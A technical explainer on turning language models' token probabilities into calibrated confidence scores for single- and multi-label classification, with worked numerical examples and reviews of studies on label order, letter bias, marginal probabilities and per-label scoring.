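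Suppose the first token for a review is "very" with probability 0.50, "positive" with 0.30, "neutral" with 0.10 and "negative" with 0.06. The remaining 0.04 belongs to tokens that begin no label. After "very", the next token is "positive" with probability 0.90 and "negative" with 0.08. The 0.50 for "very" shows that the model leans towards a strong sentiment, but not whether that sentiment is positive or negative. Multiplying the probabilities of the two tokens gives 0.45 for "very positive" and 0.04 for "very negative".

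The simplest score for a label $y$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is the sum of their log-probabilities, and length normalisation divides this sum by the number of tokens:

$$s_{\text{sum}}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}), \qquad s_{\text{norm}}(y) = \frac{s_{\text{sum}}(y)}{n}$$

A softmax over the scores of all the labels then gives shares that add up to one. Leaving out the marker that ends each answer, which Cook and Song also count, the five labels come out as follows:

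| Label | Probability of the string | Share, summed | Share, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| very positive | 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 | 47.4% | 50.4% |
| positive | 0.30 | 31.6% | 22.5% |
| neutral | 0.10 | 10.5% | 7.5% |
| negative | 0.06 | 6.3% | 4.5% |
| very negative | 0.50 × 0.08 = 0.04 | 4.2% | 15.0% |

The summed score preserves the ratios between the model's probabilities of writing each label. It tends to disadvantage long labels because each additional token multiplies the probability by at most one. Length normalisation is meant to offset this, but here it moves "very negative" from last place to third. That label's average per token is high only because it shares the probable token "very" with its opposite.

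Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, can also miss the most probable label. If the first token were "very" with probability 0.40 or "positive" with probability 0.35, and "very" were followed by "positive" 60% of the time and "negative" 40%, greedy decoding would write "very positive". That label has a probability of only 0.24, lower than the 0.35 for plain "positive". This rarely mattered in Cook and Song's tests, where greedy decoding and summed scores had the same average accuracy of 72.3% when the models wrote plain labels.

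Cook and Song compute all the scores efficiently by arranging the labels in a prefix tree, or trie, in which labels that begin with the same tokens share a branch. Many tokens in the tree have no alternative. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the labels are "SUPPORTS", "REFUTES" and "NOT ENOUGH INFO", so once the model has written "NOT", only one label remains possible. Cook and Song therefore propose scoring only the tokens at branching points, where at least two continuations lead to valid labels. On the three datasets with the most labels, this saved 88% to 96% of the decoding steps.

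Skipping the forced tokens also reduces the risk that length normalisation will change which label wins. Suppose, for simplicity, that each word in the FEVER labels is one token, and that "REFUTES" has a probability of 0.6, "NOT" 0.3 and "SUPPORTS" 0.1. If "ENOUGH" and "INFO" each follow with probability 0.99, the whole label "NOT ENOUGH INFO" has a probability of about 0.294. Dividing its log-probability by three gives a geometric mean of 0.665 per token, so the two nearly certain tokens lift it above "REFUTES". Scoring only the branching point leaves "NOT ENOUGH INFO" at 0.3, below "REFUTES" at 0.6.

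When Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, had to put its label inside a structured JSON answer, its average accuracy was 50.8% with ordinary length normalisation and 71.3% with normalisation over branching points alone. The difference was much smaller for most other models, so a comparison on a few of them could easily have missed the problem.

All these rules apply only if the scored string is a valid label. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) let 41 open models write their labels freely. When the labels were longer, the models more often wrote answers that were not on the permitted list, so the log-probability belonged to a string that might not be a label. The paper measured calibration on only one dataset, whose 60 labels mostly have one or two words.

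### Token scores and stated confidence

Cook and Song also compared token scores with two kinds of confidence that need no access to probabilities. One is verbalised confidence, which the model states in its answer as a percentage or on a scale of five phrases from "Not at all confident" (20%) to "Completely confident" (100%). The other is the frequency of the most common label among ten sampled answers. They tested eleven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without worked examples or written reasoning, on datasets with 3 to 151 labels and one correct label per input. The averages below leave out the two smallest Llama models.

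| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 72.3% | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.277 |
| Ten sampled answers | 72.4% | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| Percentage stated after the label | 72.2% | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Phrase stated after the label | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| Summed log-probability | 72.3% | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Length-normalised, branching points only | 72.3% | 0.754 | 0.185 | 0.211 |
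| Probability of a single letter | 66.7% | 0.758 | 0.256 | 0.266 |

Token scores were much better than stated or sampled confidence at identifying the answers most likely to be wrong. Their AUROC was generally between 0.74 and 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for the other two methods. A user with time to check a tenth of the labels would do better to select them by token score.

The token scores were poor as literal probabilities, with an ECE of 0.223, only slightly better than the 0.277 that comes from claiming certainty every time. The five phrases had the best ECE and also the lowest Brier score in the table, so their advantage is not just a result of how ECE bins the scores. But with so few levels, right and wrong answers often get the same confidence, and remapping the levels to other numbers cannot separate them. Scaling down overconfident token scores, by contrast, preserves their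 ranking.

Length normalisation already moves the labels' probabilities closer together in some cases. If two labels have two tokens each, it halves their log-probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25 once rescaled to sum to 1. This probably explains part of the lower ECE of the normalised scores. If so, the improvement depends on how many tokens the labels have, and a different list of labels could remove it.

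The sampling result is partly due to the settings. Cook and Song drew the answers at a temperature of 0.5, which doubles every logit before the softmax. This turns a 70/30 split between two labels into about 84/16, so even unlimited samples would not have recovered the model's original probabilities. Using ten samples also limits the estimates to steps of 10 percentage points.

The comparison with Jev, the commercial classifier that Rajput and colleagues also tested, gives a sense of what is possible without special training:

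| System and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 78.8% | 0.801 | 0.086 | 0.134 |
| Gemma 4 31B, token scores | 80.2% | 0.775 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 4 31B, stated phrase | 80.2% | 0.673 | 0.107 | 0.140 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, length-normalised token scores | 75.1% | 0.793 | 0.053 | 0.142 |

Gemma was slightly more accurate than Jev, but nearly all its token scores must have been close to 1, since a score of 1 for every answer would have given an ECE of about 0.20. Qwen had the lowest ECE but was less accurate. Only Jev did well on all four measures, though not by a wide margin. The open models had an advantage because Cook and Song picked the best combinations of model and method after seeing the results on the same data. It is also not known whether any of the systems, including Jev, had been trained on these public datasets.

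### Letters in place of words

Developers often avoid the problems of long labels by assigning each label a letter and asking for only the letter. Every label is then a single token, so the model needs only one step. In Cook and Song's tests, this preserved discrimination but lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average. Accuracy fell less for larger models. With plain-text answers, Gemma 4 31B went from 80.1% to 79.5%, while the small Gemma 4 E2B went from 63.9% to 54.5%. A plausible reason is that the model must remember which letter stands for which label while classifying the text.

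Models may also favour a letter regardless of what it stands for. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, measured this while preparing a method for testing calibration when probabilities are hidden. They asked four models whether statements were true, first with A for true and B for false, and then the other way round. The probability that a statement is true should not depend on the letters, but it changed by these average amounts:

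| Model | Average change when A and B swap |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 23.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0 points |

For Mistral, a statement might score 0.80 under one assignment of letters to "True" and "False" and 0.57 under the other. A user who accepts statements scoring above 0.7 would accept or reject it depending on an arbitrary choice of letters. Because A always came first in the prompt, swapping the letters also reversed the order of "True" and "False", so the changes in score combine the effects of letter and position.

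Plaud and colleagues assign the letters at random for each question, so that the model's preference for one letter favours neither answer over a whole dataset. This is enough for estimating averages, but each individual score is still too high or too low. To correct an individual score, one can call the model a second time with the letters swapped and average the answer's log-odds from the two calls. If the preference adds a constant to the log-odds of A, it cancels exactly, and probabilities of 0.80 and 0.57 for the same answer combine to about 0.70.

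### When the first token is not the answer

A model may begin its answer with a word such as "The" or "Let" instead of a label's letter, so the letters' probabilities at the first step may not match how often it chooses each label. Suppose "The" has a probability of 0.90, "A" 0.06 and "C" 0.04. Dividing A's probability by the total for the two letters gives 60%. But if the model goes on to choose C in 80% of the answers that begin with "The" and A in the other 20%, the probability that it answers C is 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.76. The 60% describes only the 10% of answers that begin with "A" or "C", and some of those may use "A" as the first word of a sentence rather than as a label.

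Wang and colleagues, whom Cook and Song cite, described this mismatch in instruction-tuned models in 2024. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) show how much it can affect an evaluation. They tested five small instruction-tuned models on ARC-Challenge, a science test whose questions mostly have four options. With prompts that asked for a direct answer, the models averaged between 71% and 90%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, a program that looked for the answer at the start of the text scored them at 10% to 20%, mostly below random guessing.

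The models could still answer the science questions. Searching the same texts for phrases such as "Final answer" recovered 94% of the lost accuracy on average. Adding "Final answer:" to the end of each text and forcing the model to choose a letter recovered all of it. In these cases the first token was a poor indicator of the model's answer, so its probability could not have been a good measure of confidence in that answer.

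Karmakar and Chatterjee also varied the prompts for four other datasets and computed ECE twice, once from the letter's probability over the whole vocabulary (raw) and once from its share of the probability on the valid letters (normalised). Across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the two values differed by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in 24% of the combinations.

| Change to the prompt | Average difference between the two ECE values |
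|---|---|
| Three worked examples | 0.247 |
| Different output format | 0.173 |
| Paraphrase | 0.135 |
| No explicit instruction | 0.107 |
| Instruction before the question | 0.085 |

The most extreme case was Mistral 7B classifying sentiment with a changed output format, where the raw ECE was 0.891 and the normalised ECE was 0.066. The raw confidence must have been far too low, because normalising can only raise it. The model chose well between the two labels but put most of its probability on tokens that were not labels. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend the normalised version for comparing studies and ask researchers to state which version they used.

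A developer can reduce the mismatch by asking for only the label, or by supplying the start of the answer so that the label must come next. Cook and Song found that when the prompt asked for the plain label, most models with at least 4 billion parameters gave almost the same answers whether or not the software restricted them to valid labels.

Letting the model reason first and reading the label's probability at the end solves the problem of position but creates another. If the reasoning concludes that the answer is C, the letter C will follow with a probability near 1. Another run might conclude that the answer is A and give that letter an equally high probability. The final probability then mostly measures whether the letter agrees with the preceding text, and the model's uncertainty between A and C appears only in the differences between runs.

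## What do the probabilities mean when a model writes several labels in a row?

For a multi-label task, a developer can let the model answer with a list, such as "Art, Sports". Each label's token probability is then the probability that the label comes next, given the prompt and the labels already written. This differs from the label confidence, which is the probability that the label belongs on the list at all. The token probabilities can be mistaken for separate confidences because both can be close to 1, which would be impossible for two labels at a single step.

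Even the first label's probability may depend on text the model has already written. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* studies LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier that writes "unsafe" and then the codes of the categories that a text violates, such as "S1, S3". Suppose it gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.55 and then "S1" a probability of 0.95. The 0.95 is the probability of "S1" given that the model has already written "unsafe". The probability of the output up to that point is 0.55 × 0.95, or about 0.52.

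### A perfect generator

Suppose that for a group of similar texts the correct set of labels is {A, B} in 60% of cases and {A} in the other 40%, and that nothing in the texts indicates which. The confidence in A should then be 1.0, and the confidence in B should be 0.6. Now imagine a perfect generator, which writes each possible list exactly as often as that list is correct. Its probabilities at each step depend on the order in which it writes the labels:

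| Writing order | First step | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A 0.70, B 0.30 | B 0.43, stop 0.57 | A 1.00 |
| Alphabetical | A 1.00, B 0 | B 0.60, stop 0.40 | (B never comes first) |
| Reverse alphabetical | A 0.40, B 0.60 | stop 1.00 | A 1.00 |

B applies to 60% of the texts. If the labels are written in random order, half of the {A, B} lists begin with B, so the first step gives B a probability of 0.3 and A a probability of 0.7. Lists that begin with A and continue with B make up 30% of all lists, so the probability of B after A is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Neither 0.3 nor 0.43 is the 0.6 that a user needs. If the labels are written in alphabetical order, the first step gives B a probability of zero, because every list that contains B begins with A.

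As with the headlines about both sport and art, the probabilities at the first step don't give the confidence in each label, even though the generator makes no mistakes. When the labels have a fixed order, the first-step probability is certain to be right only for the first label in that order, because the generator always writes that label first when it applies.

The second step in alphabetical order gives B the correct 0.6 only because A always applies. Suppose instead that anger and disgust each apply to half of a group of similar messages, and that 90% of the angry messages also express disgust. After writing "anger", a perfect generator gives "disgust" a probability of 0.9, but the calibrated confidence in disgust is 0.5. If "anger" was a mistake, the 0.9 is conditioned on a label that doesn't apply.

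Qin, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting RNN Sequence Prediction Model to Multi-label Set Prediction*, give a real example of how label order distorts these probabilities. They trained a recurrent neural network, an older kind of sequence model, to write the editors' tags for articles in *The Guardian*, starting with the most frequent tag. In the training data, the tag Exhibition occurred with Tate Modern 22 times and with Tate Britain 12 times, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. But Tate Modern came immediately after Exhibition 19 times and Tate Britain only 3 times, a ratio of more than 6 to 1. The network wrote Tate Modern for an article that should have been tagged Tate Britain.

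The output format can also move the uncertainty to a token that is not a label. Many developers ask for a bracketed list, such as ["A", "B"]. The punctuation after A then determines whether another label follows. If the labels are in alphabetical order, the perfect generator gives the comma a probability of 0.6 and the closing bracket 0.4. After the comma, B has a probability of 1.0. A program that records only the labels' probabilities would report 1.0 for both and miss the 40% chance that B does not apply.

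The same happens if the model writes the number of labels first. *Conditional set generation using Seq2seq models* (Madaan, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2022) combines this method with a careful choice of label order, and reports an average relative improvement of 20% on four datasets. But in the {A, B} example, such a model would give "2" a probability of 0.6 and "1" a probability of 0.4, and if the labels followed in alphabetical order, each would have a probability of 1.0.

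### Step-by-step probabilities in Llama 3

Ma and colleagues measured these probabilities in Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta. They used models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a version with supervised fine-tuning on the task. Every prompt contained ten worked examples. Three of their four datasets call for subjective judgement:

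- SemEval consists of tweets with 11 possible emotions.
- GoEmotions has 27 emotions, which Ma and colleagues merged into seven.
- MFRC consists of Reddit posts with six moral foundations, such as care and loyalty.

The fourth, Boxes, has objective answers. The model reads a description of objects moving between boxes and lists what a box contains.

At each point where a label began, Ma and colleagues computed each label's share of the probability and compared the two highest. The larger and fine-tuned models tended to put nearly all of the probability on one label. On SemEval, the 8B base model most often gave its top label around 40%, while the top shares of the 70B instruction-tuned and fine-tuned models clustered near 100%. When the models began a second label, the probability was about as concentrated as it had been for the first, but on a different label.

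If the probabilities at the first step ranked the labels by confidence, we might expect the model to write the second-ranked label next. The table shows how often it did, among cases where it wrote a second label. Ma and colleagues did not fine-tune models on Boxes.

| Llama 3 version | SemEval | GoEmotions | MFRC | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B base | 40.1% | 50.2% | 11.8% | 57.4% |
| 8B instruction-tuned | 42.6% | 57.9% | 30.7% | 57.8% |
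| 8B fine-tuned | 30.8% | 78.9% | 52.5% | – |
| 70B base | 44.5% | 69.6% | 12.0% | 51.6% |
| 70B instruction-tuned | 51.9% | 77.3% | 57.3% | 57.9% |
| 70B fine-tuned | 42.6% | 77.8% | 45.2% | – |

Ma and colleagues emphasise how often the next label was not the runner-up. This happened in 48.1% to 69.2% of cases on SemEval and 22.2% to 49.8% on GoEmotions, although their chart shows a match rate of 78.9%, which would make the lower GoEmotions figure 21.1%. They conclude that the probabilities at each step are informative only about the current label. That goes too far for these two datasets. On SemEval, the runner-up matched the next label 31% to 52% of the time, while a random choice among the ten remaining emotions would match it 10% of the time. The exception is the base models on MFRC, where the runner-up matched the next label 12% of the time, less than the 20% expected from a random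 choice among the five remaining labels.

If the runner-up was not the next label the model wrote, it usually did not appear later in the list either. It never appeared in 78% to 90% of such cases on SemEval and 91% to 99% on GoEmotions. This must be partly because many lists ended after two labels, which left no later position for the runner-up.

The probabilities also gave little indication of when a model would stop. Ma and colleagues found a higher second share when another label was coming for the base models on MFRC, but in most other settings the shares looked the same whether or not the list continued. The worked examples had a much clearer effect, as the proportion of answers with several labels roughly followed the proportion of examples with several labels. The chance of a second label therefore depends partly on how the developer wrote the prompt.

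The first version of the paper covered only Llama. The published version adds the Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters and reports the same patterns. On SemEval, the runner-up label did not come next in 40% to 55% of cases. The published version also adds Medusa, a model with extra output layers that predict several tokens at once, and reports a figure of 42% for it. The patterns are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Llama, but the same group ran the added tests, and both main model families date from 2024.

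*Koa-decision* (Dai, Pentyala and colleagues, Salesforce, 2026) cites the finding but does not repeat the experiment. Its system classifies with a single output token, and for multi-label tasks it is trained to spread its probability over all the relevant labels. A label's probability therefore no longer depends on earlier labels, but because the probabilities sum to one, a higher probability for one label leaves less for the others.

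### Does language modelling interfere with classification?

Ma and colleagues infer that the distribution at any one step does not reflect the model's confidence in each label. The example of the perfect generator supports this, because its distribution at a single step would not reflect its confidence either. They also suggest that language modelling interferes with classification, because writing one token at a time makes the model's distribution spike at every step. Their evidence for this is weaker, since a correct sequence model would produce most of the same patterns.

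Suppose the correct set is {anger, sadness} for 60% of a group of similar tweets and {fear} for the other 40%, and that a perfect generator writes labels alphabetically. At the first step, it gives anger a probability of 0.6, fear 0.4 and sadness 0. If it writes "anger", the probability of sadness then rises from 0 to 1.0. Fear ranked second at the first step because it was an alternative to anger, even though the two never appear in the same set. If {anger, sadness} were correct for every tweet, the generator would correctly put all of its probability on one label at each step.

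The prompts presented the labels alphabetically, in both the instructions and the worked examples, and the 8B Llama models kept to that order in 96.4% of their predictions. A label late in the alphabet should therefore have a low probability at the first step whenever an earlier label is likely to apply.

This also casts doubt on the suggestion that models write the most likely label first. Ma and colleagues base that suggestion on the lower accuracy of second labels, but second labels could be less accurate simply because the models sometimes gave two labels to a text that needed only one.

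It is also unsurprising that the label probabilities show no sign that the list is about to end. When the perfect generator writes labels in alphabetical order, it gives A a probability of 1.0 at the first step whether or not B will follow. The prompts asked for bracketed lists, so the punctuation after each label determined whether the list ended, and the comparison of label shares leaves punctuation out.

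Writing one token at a time can't fully explain the spikes either. The 8B base model also writes labels one by one, yet its top share on SemEval was usually about 40%. Model size and later training must account for much of the difference between the models.

Disagreement among human annotators is better evidence that the sharp steps are miscalibrated. Their agreement, as Cohen's kappa, was 0.27 on GoEmotions and 0.21 on MFRC, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When annotators disagree this much, a calibrated forecast of their labels could hardly be near 100% for most texts, whatever order the labels are written in. This suggests that the model is overconfident, but not that the list format is the cause, since a model that wrote a single label could be overconfident in the same way.

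### Later labels inside the model

To find out whether a model has already settled on its later labels when it writes the first, Ma and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal state. For each label, they trained a logistic regression on the state of the last layer at the first label's token, to predict whether the model would write that label anywhere in its list. They then tested the probes separately on the labels after the first. The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the proportion of predicted labels that are right) and recall (the proportion of right labels that the probe finds). These are the results for the 70B instruction-tuned model:

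| Dataset | All labels the model wrote | Labels after the first |
|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 0.856 | 0.440 |
| MFRC | 0.819 | 0.550 |
| SemEval | 0.844 | 0.758 |

The drop was larger for most other versions. F1 for the 8B instruction-tuned model on MFRC fell from 0.877 to 0.074. Ma and colleagues conclude that the state at the first label does not contain enough information to predict later labels, and that the models choose labels one at a time.

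The SemEval result does not fit this conclusion well. SemEval's reference answers give two or more emotions to 86% of the tweets, compared with 9% of the texts in GoEmotions and less than 4% in MFRC. If the models' own lists differed similarly, there were far fewer later labels for the probes to detect on GoEmotions and MFRC, and rarer positive cases lower F1 even if the probe is equally good.

For example, a probe that detects 80% of the positive cases and gives a false alarm on 5% of the negative ones has an F1 of 0.83 if 300 of 1,000 cases are positive. If only 30 are positive, the false alarms outnumber the hits and the F1 falls to 0.47, a drop about as large as the one on GoEmotions. AUROC does not depend on how common the positive cases are, so it would be a better test of whether the information is missing.

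A probe of one layer at one position also can't rule out that the information exists elsewhere in the network. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) looked at every layer of instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B while the models listed three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They converted each layer's output into logits to see which answers that layer made more or less likely.

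At every step, the middle and later layers raised the logits of all three answers, including those the model had not yet written. Layers near the end then lowered the logits of the answers already written. The earlier answers strongly affected the next one. When Yan and Jia corrupted the earlier answers' tokens and then restored the original activity in selected parts of the network, the probability of the next answer changed by up to about 0.55.

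This contradicts the simple picture that a model starts working on the second item only after it has finished the first. An answer can have a near-zero probability and still have substantial support inside the model, because an answer whose logit is 5 below the top one gets less than 1% of the probability. But recalling facts is different from classifying a text, and Yan and Jia analysed only lists in which all three answers were correct. For songs and films, that was 10% to 15% of the lists.

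### The effect of label order

When Ma and colleagues reversed the order of the labels in the prompt, 71.9% of the 8B models' predictions followed the reversed order and 15.9% were still alphabetical. When they put the labels in random order, 40.1% of predictions followed that order and 35.2% were alphabetical. The last two figures may mean little, since a list of two labels has an even chance of matching any given order.

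Ma and colleagues suggest that future work might combine the first-step probabilities from several orders. A simple average would not be enough, because the averaged probabilities still sum to one. For the perfect generator, averaging the alphabetical and reverse alphabetical orders gives 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the same as writing in random order, whereas the correct confidences are 1.0 and 0.6.

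*Order Matters* (2015) studied how to write sets as sequences before today's language models existed. In theory, order should make no difference, because by the chain rule every order of the same variables gives the same joint probability, and a sufficiently powerful model could learn any of them. In practice, a recurrent network that wrote out the grammatical structure of sentences reached an F1 of 89.5% in one order and 81.5% in another. In a simpler test, all the other variables depended on a single one. With 20,000 training examples, the network could learn the joint distribution in either order, but with fewer it generally learned more easily when that variable came first.

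Training on randomly ordered lists also has a drawback, because a perfectly trained network must then divide its probability equally among all the orders of a set. Five labels have 120 orders, so even if the network puts all its probability on the correct set, each list has a probability below 1%. Training on a single order instead concentrates probability on that order. Madaan and colleagues note that if A always precedes B in the training data, the model will give the list "B, A" a probability of almost zero, although it names the same set as "A, B".

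Madaan and colleagues also show that if the labels are independent given the input, their order does not affect the probability of the whole set. Order can still affect the probabilities at individual steps. In the {A, B} example, A always applies, so whether B applies is independent of it, but the probability of A at the first step can be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0, depending on the order.

*A Deep Reinforced Sequence-to-Set Model for Multi-Label Text Classification* (2018) compared sorted and shuffled labels on newswire stories with 103 topics. The sequence model's F1 was 0.868 with sorted labels and 0.859 with shuffled ones. That is a decline of less than one percentage point, though the paper calls it drastic. Recall and precision changed more, with recall falling from 0.848 to 0.811 and precision rising from 0.889 to 0.913. The network trained on shuffled labels apparently wrote shorter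 lists, so it missed more labels but added fewer wrong ones.

One response was to let the network find its own order, as in *Order-free Learning Alleviating Exposure Bias in Multi-label Classification* (2019). Qin and colleagues did this by training on the total probability of a label set, summed over all its orders. For one news story, the most probable single list had four labels and a probability of only 0.024. The correct set of six labels had a total probability of 0.161, spread over many orders, so a user who looked only at the top list would have missed two correct labels. A network trained on one fixed order put almost all of a set's probability on that order, so summing over orders made almost no difference.

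The order can also favour some labels over others. *Cluster-Guided Label Generation in Extreme Multi-Label Classification* (2023) found a trade-off between writing frequent labels first and writing rare labels first. Writing rare labels first improved results for those labels. Shuffling the labels made performance considerably worse.

More recent models are still sensitive to order. *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction* (2025) had models decide on each label in a fixed set for every text, and varied only the order of the decisions. On a dataset of toxic comments, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 84.2% in the standard order, 82.6% in reverse and 85.8% in the best order. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the figures were 76.2%, 71.0% and 78.9%.

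## How can a separate score be obtained for each label?

A developer can score a label by adding up the probabilities of all the lists that contain it. For a perfect generator, this total does not depend on the order of the labels, even though the probability at each step does. The developer can also ask the model about each label separately, or train a classifier with a separate output for each label.

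### Scores from the written list

In *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, Praharaj and Kasundra compare three scores for the categories that Llama Guard writes after "unsafe". The conditional probability is the probability of the label's token given everything before it. The joint probability multiplies this by the probabilities of all the earlier output tokens. In the earlier example, S1 has a conditional probability of 0.95 and a joint probability of 0.55 × 0.95, or about 0.52.

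Computing a label's conditional or joint probability takes no more computation than writing the list, but both scores depend on which list the model writes. When the perfect generator for {A, B} uses random order and writes "A, B", the conditional probability of B is 0.43 and its joint probability is 0.7 × 0.43 = 0.30. The correct confidence in B is 0.6. The joint probability is too low because it leaves out the lists that begin with B.

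Labels that the model does not write get no score. For *MADE*, a benchmark of reports about problems with medical devices, Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) had to assume a confidence of zero for every label missing from a model's output.

The marginal probability solves both problems in principle, because it covers all outputs $T$ that contain the label $c$:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{T \,\text{containing}\, c} P(T \mid x)$$

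In the random-order example, B comes first with probability 0.3 and after A with probability 0.7 × 0.43 ≈ 0.3. These add up to 0.6, the correct probability for B. For A, the sum is 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.0, which is also correct.

The sum also removes the influence of earlier labels. In the example of anger and disgust, where each label applies to half of the messages, disgust has a conditional probability of 0.9 after "anger", so the joint probability of both labels is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Messages that express disgust without anger add 0.05, which gives the correct marginal probability of 0.5 for disgust.

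A label can have a substantial marginal probability even if the model doesn't write it. Suppose Llama Guard writes "unsafe" with probability 0.55, then lists S3 first 5% of the time and S1 first the other 95%, and adds S3 after S1 30% of the time. The marginal probability of S3 is then 0.55 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30), or about 0.18, although greedy decoding may output only S1.

These sums give the right confidence only because the generator is perfect. For a real model, the marginal probability is the probability that the model writes the label. If S1 applies to 60% of texts of a certain kind but the model writes it for 90% of them, the marginal probability will be 0.9, however precisely one computes it.

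### Searching through the possible lists

An exact sum is rarely practical. With 14 labels there are already 2,380 different lists of one to three labels, and a model can also write other text. Praharaj and Kasundra approximate the sum with a search:

1. Compute the probabilities of the next token, and keep the most probable tokens up to a combined probability of, for example, 0.99.
2. Add each of these tokens to the text in turn and multiply the probabilities along the way. If the text now ends with a label, add the product to that label's total.
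3. Continue from each extended text in the same way. Stop when the model ends its output, the text reaches a maximum length, or the product falls below 0.0000001.

Another rule saves time by skipping the remaining options wherever the end-of-output token has a probability above 0.7. This could make the scores of later labels too low. For example, if the model would stop after S1 with probability 0.75 and add another label with probability 0.25, a search that tries the most probable token first never reaches the longer lists. A label's score is too high if the model repeats the label, because the search counts it each time. Ma and colleagues saw smaller Llama models repeat labels in a few cases.

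Praharaj and Kasundra tested the scores on two datasets. For the first, they had language models generate about 2,300 texts, each meant to violate at least two or three safety categories, and kept a text only if at least two of three other models confirmed its intended categories. The second was BeaverTails, a public safety benchmark. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over labels. It omits the joint probability because it was always within 0.002 of the conditional one.

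| Model | Synthetic, conditional | Synthetic, marginal | BeaverTails, conditional | BeaverTails, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.756 | 0.824 | 0.649 | 0.705 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.777 | 0.906 | 0.640 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.876 | 0.934 | 0.677 | 0.809 |

The marginal probability was better in every case. Much of its advantage probably comes from the labels the model did not write. The conditional probability cannot rank these labels if they all score zero. For example, a model that writes 60% of the labels that apply and 5% of those that don't apply has an AUROC of 0.775 even if every written label gets the same score. Llama Guard 3's AUROC of 0.777 may therefore depend little on the probabilities.

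Choosing labels with the marginal scores also worked somewhat better. Llama Guard 3's F1 rose from 0.701 to 0.768 on the synthetic texts and from 0.418 to 0.449 on BeaverTails.

Neither AUROC nor F1 tests calibration, since AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores and F1 only on which scores lie above the threshold. The results show that the marginal probability ranks labels better, but they don't show that a label with a score of 0.8 applies 80% of the time.

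A simpler way to estimate the marginal probability is to draw many lists from the model at its original probabilities and use the fraction that contain the label. With 100 lists, an estimate of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.05. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the sample can miss rare labels entirely. A label with a marginal probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of not appearing in any of the 100 lists.

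### The highest share at any step

Ma and colleagues propose a score that needs much less computation because it uses only the list the model has already written. They record every label's share of the probability at each step where the model writes a label, then take each label's highest share as its score. If "anger" has 0.95 at the first step and "sadness" has 0.97 at the second, both receive a high score, which would not be possible with a single step.

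This score has no simple interpretation as a probability, because it doesn't account for how likely the model was to reach each step. With the random-order generator, the most probable list is A alone, since stopping after A has probability 0.57. B's highest share is then the 0.3 from the first step, half the correct value. If a random draw for the same input instead produces "A, B", B is the only label left at the second step, so its share among the labels is 1.0 and its score rises to 1.0.

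Listing the labels in a fixed order does not always help. In a bracketed list in alphabetical order, B would score 1.0 whenever the model writes it, because the uncertainty about including B is in the probability of the comma before it.

### Comparing each label with "none"

A language model's logits have no meaningful overall level, but a model that may answer "none" has a natural reference point. Ma and colleagues subtract the logit of "none" from each label's logit at the first step and pass the difference through a sigmoid:

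$$s_c = \sigma(z_c - z_{\text{none}}) = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_{\text{none}}}$$

The second form follows from the softmax formula and shows that the score is the label's share of the combined probability of that label and "none". Because each label is compared only with "none", several labels can score close to 1 at the same time. The method needs only one prompt.

However, a label can be far more probable than "none" and still be wrong. Suppose that, for an angry message, a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "anger", 0.03 to "sadness", 0.01 to "fear", 0.005 to "joy" and 0.0001 to "none". The four emotions then score about 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98. The message clearly expresses some emotion, so the model gives "none" a very low probability, and even unlikely emotions score close to 1.

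### One question for each label

The most direct method is to ask about each label in a separate prompt and use the probability of "yes" as that label's score. "Yes" and "no" share the probability, which is appropriate because a label either applies or doesn't. A softmax over two options equals a sigmoid of the difference between their logits, so the score has the same form as a multi-label classifier's. Scores for different labels don't have to sum to 1, so two labels can both score 0.95, or every label can score 0.02.

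The wording of the question can affect the scores. Ma and colleagues asked whether a label was "reasonable" or "unreasonable" for a text, because with "yes" and "no" the models sometimes named a more suitable label even if both labels applied. But a label can be reasonable without being the one most annotators would choose, so this wording may encourage high scores. One answer word can also have an advantage over the other that is unrelated to the text, as "kind" had over "cruel".

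The scores stay separate only if they are not rescaled to sum to one across labels. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) rescales them for tasks with one correct class. Its method prompts the model to judge whether each class is true, then divides each class's probability of "true" by the total for all classes. In a multi-label task, this would turn scores of 0.95 and 0.90 into 0.51 and 0.49, and scores of 0.02 and 0.01 into 0.67 and 0.33.

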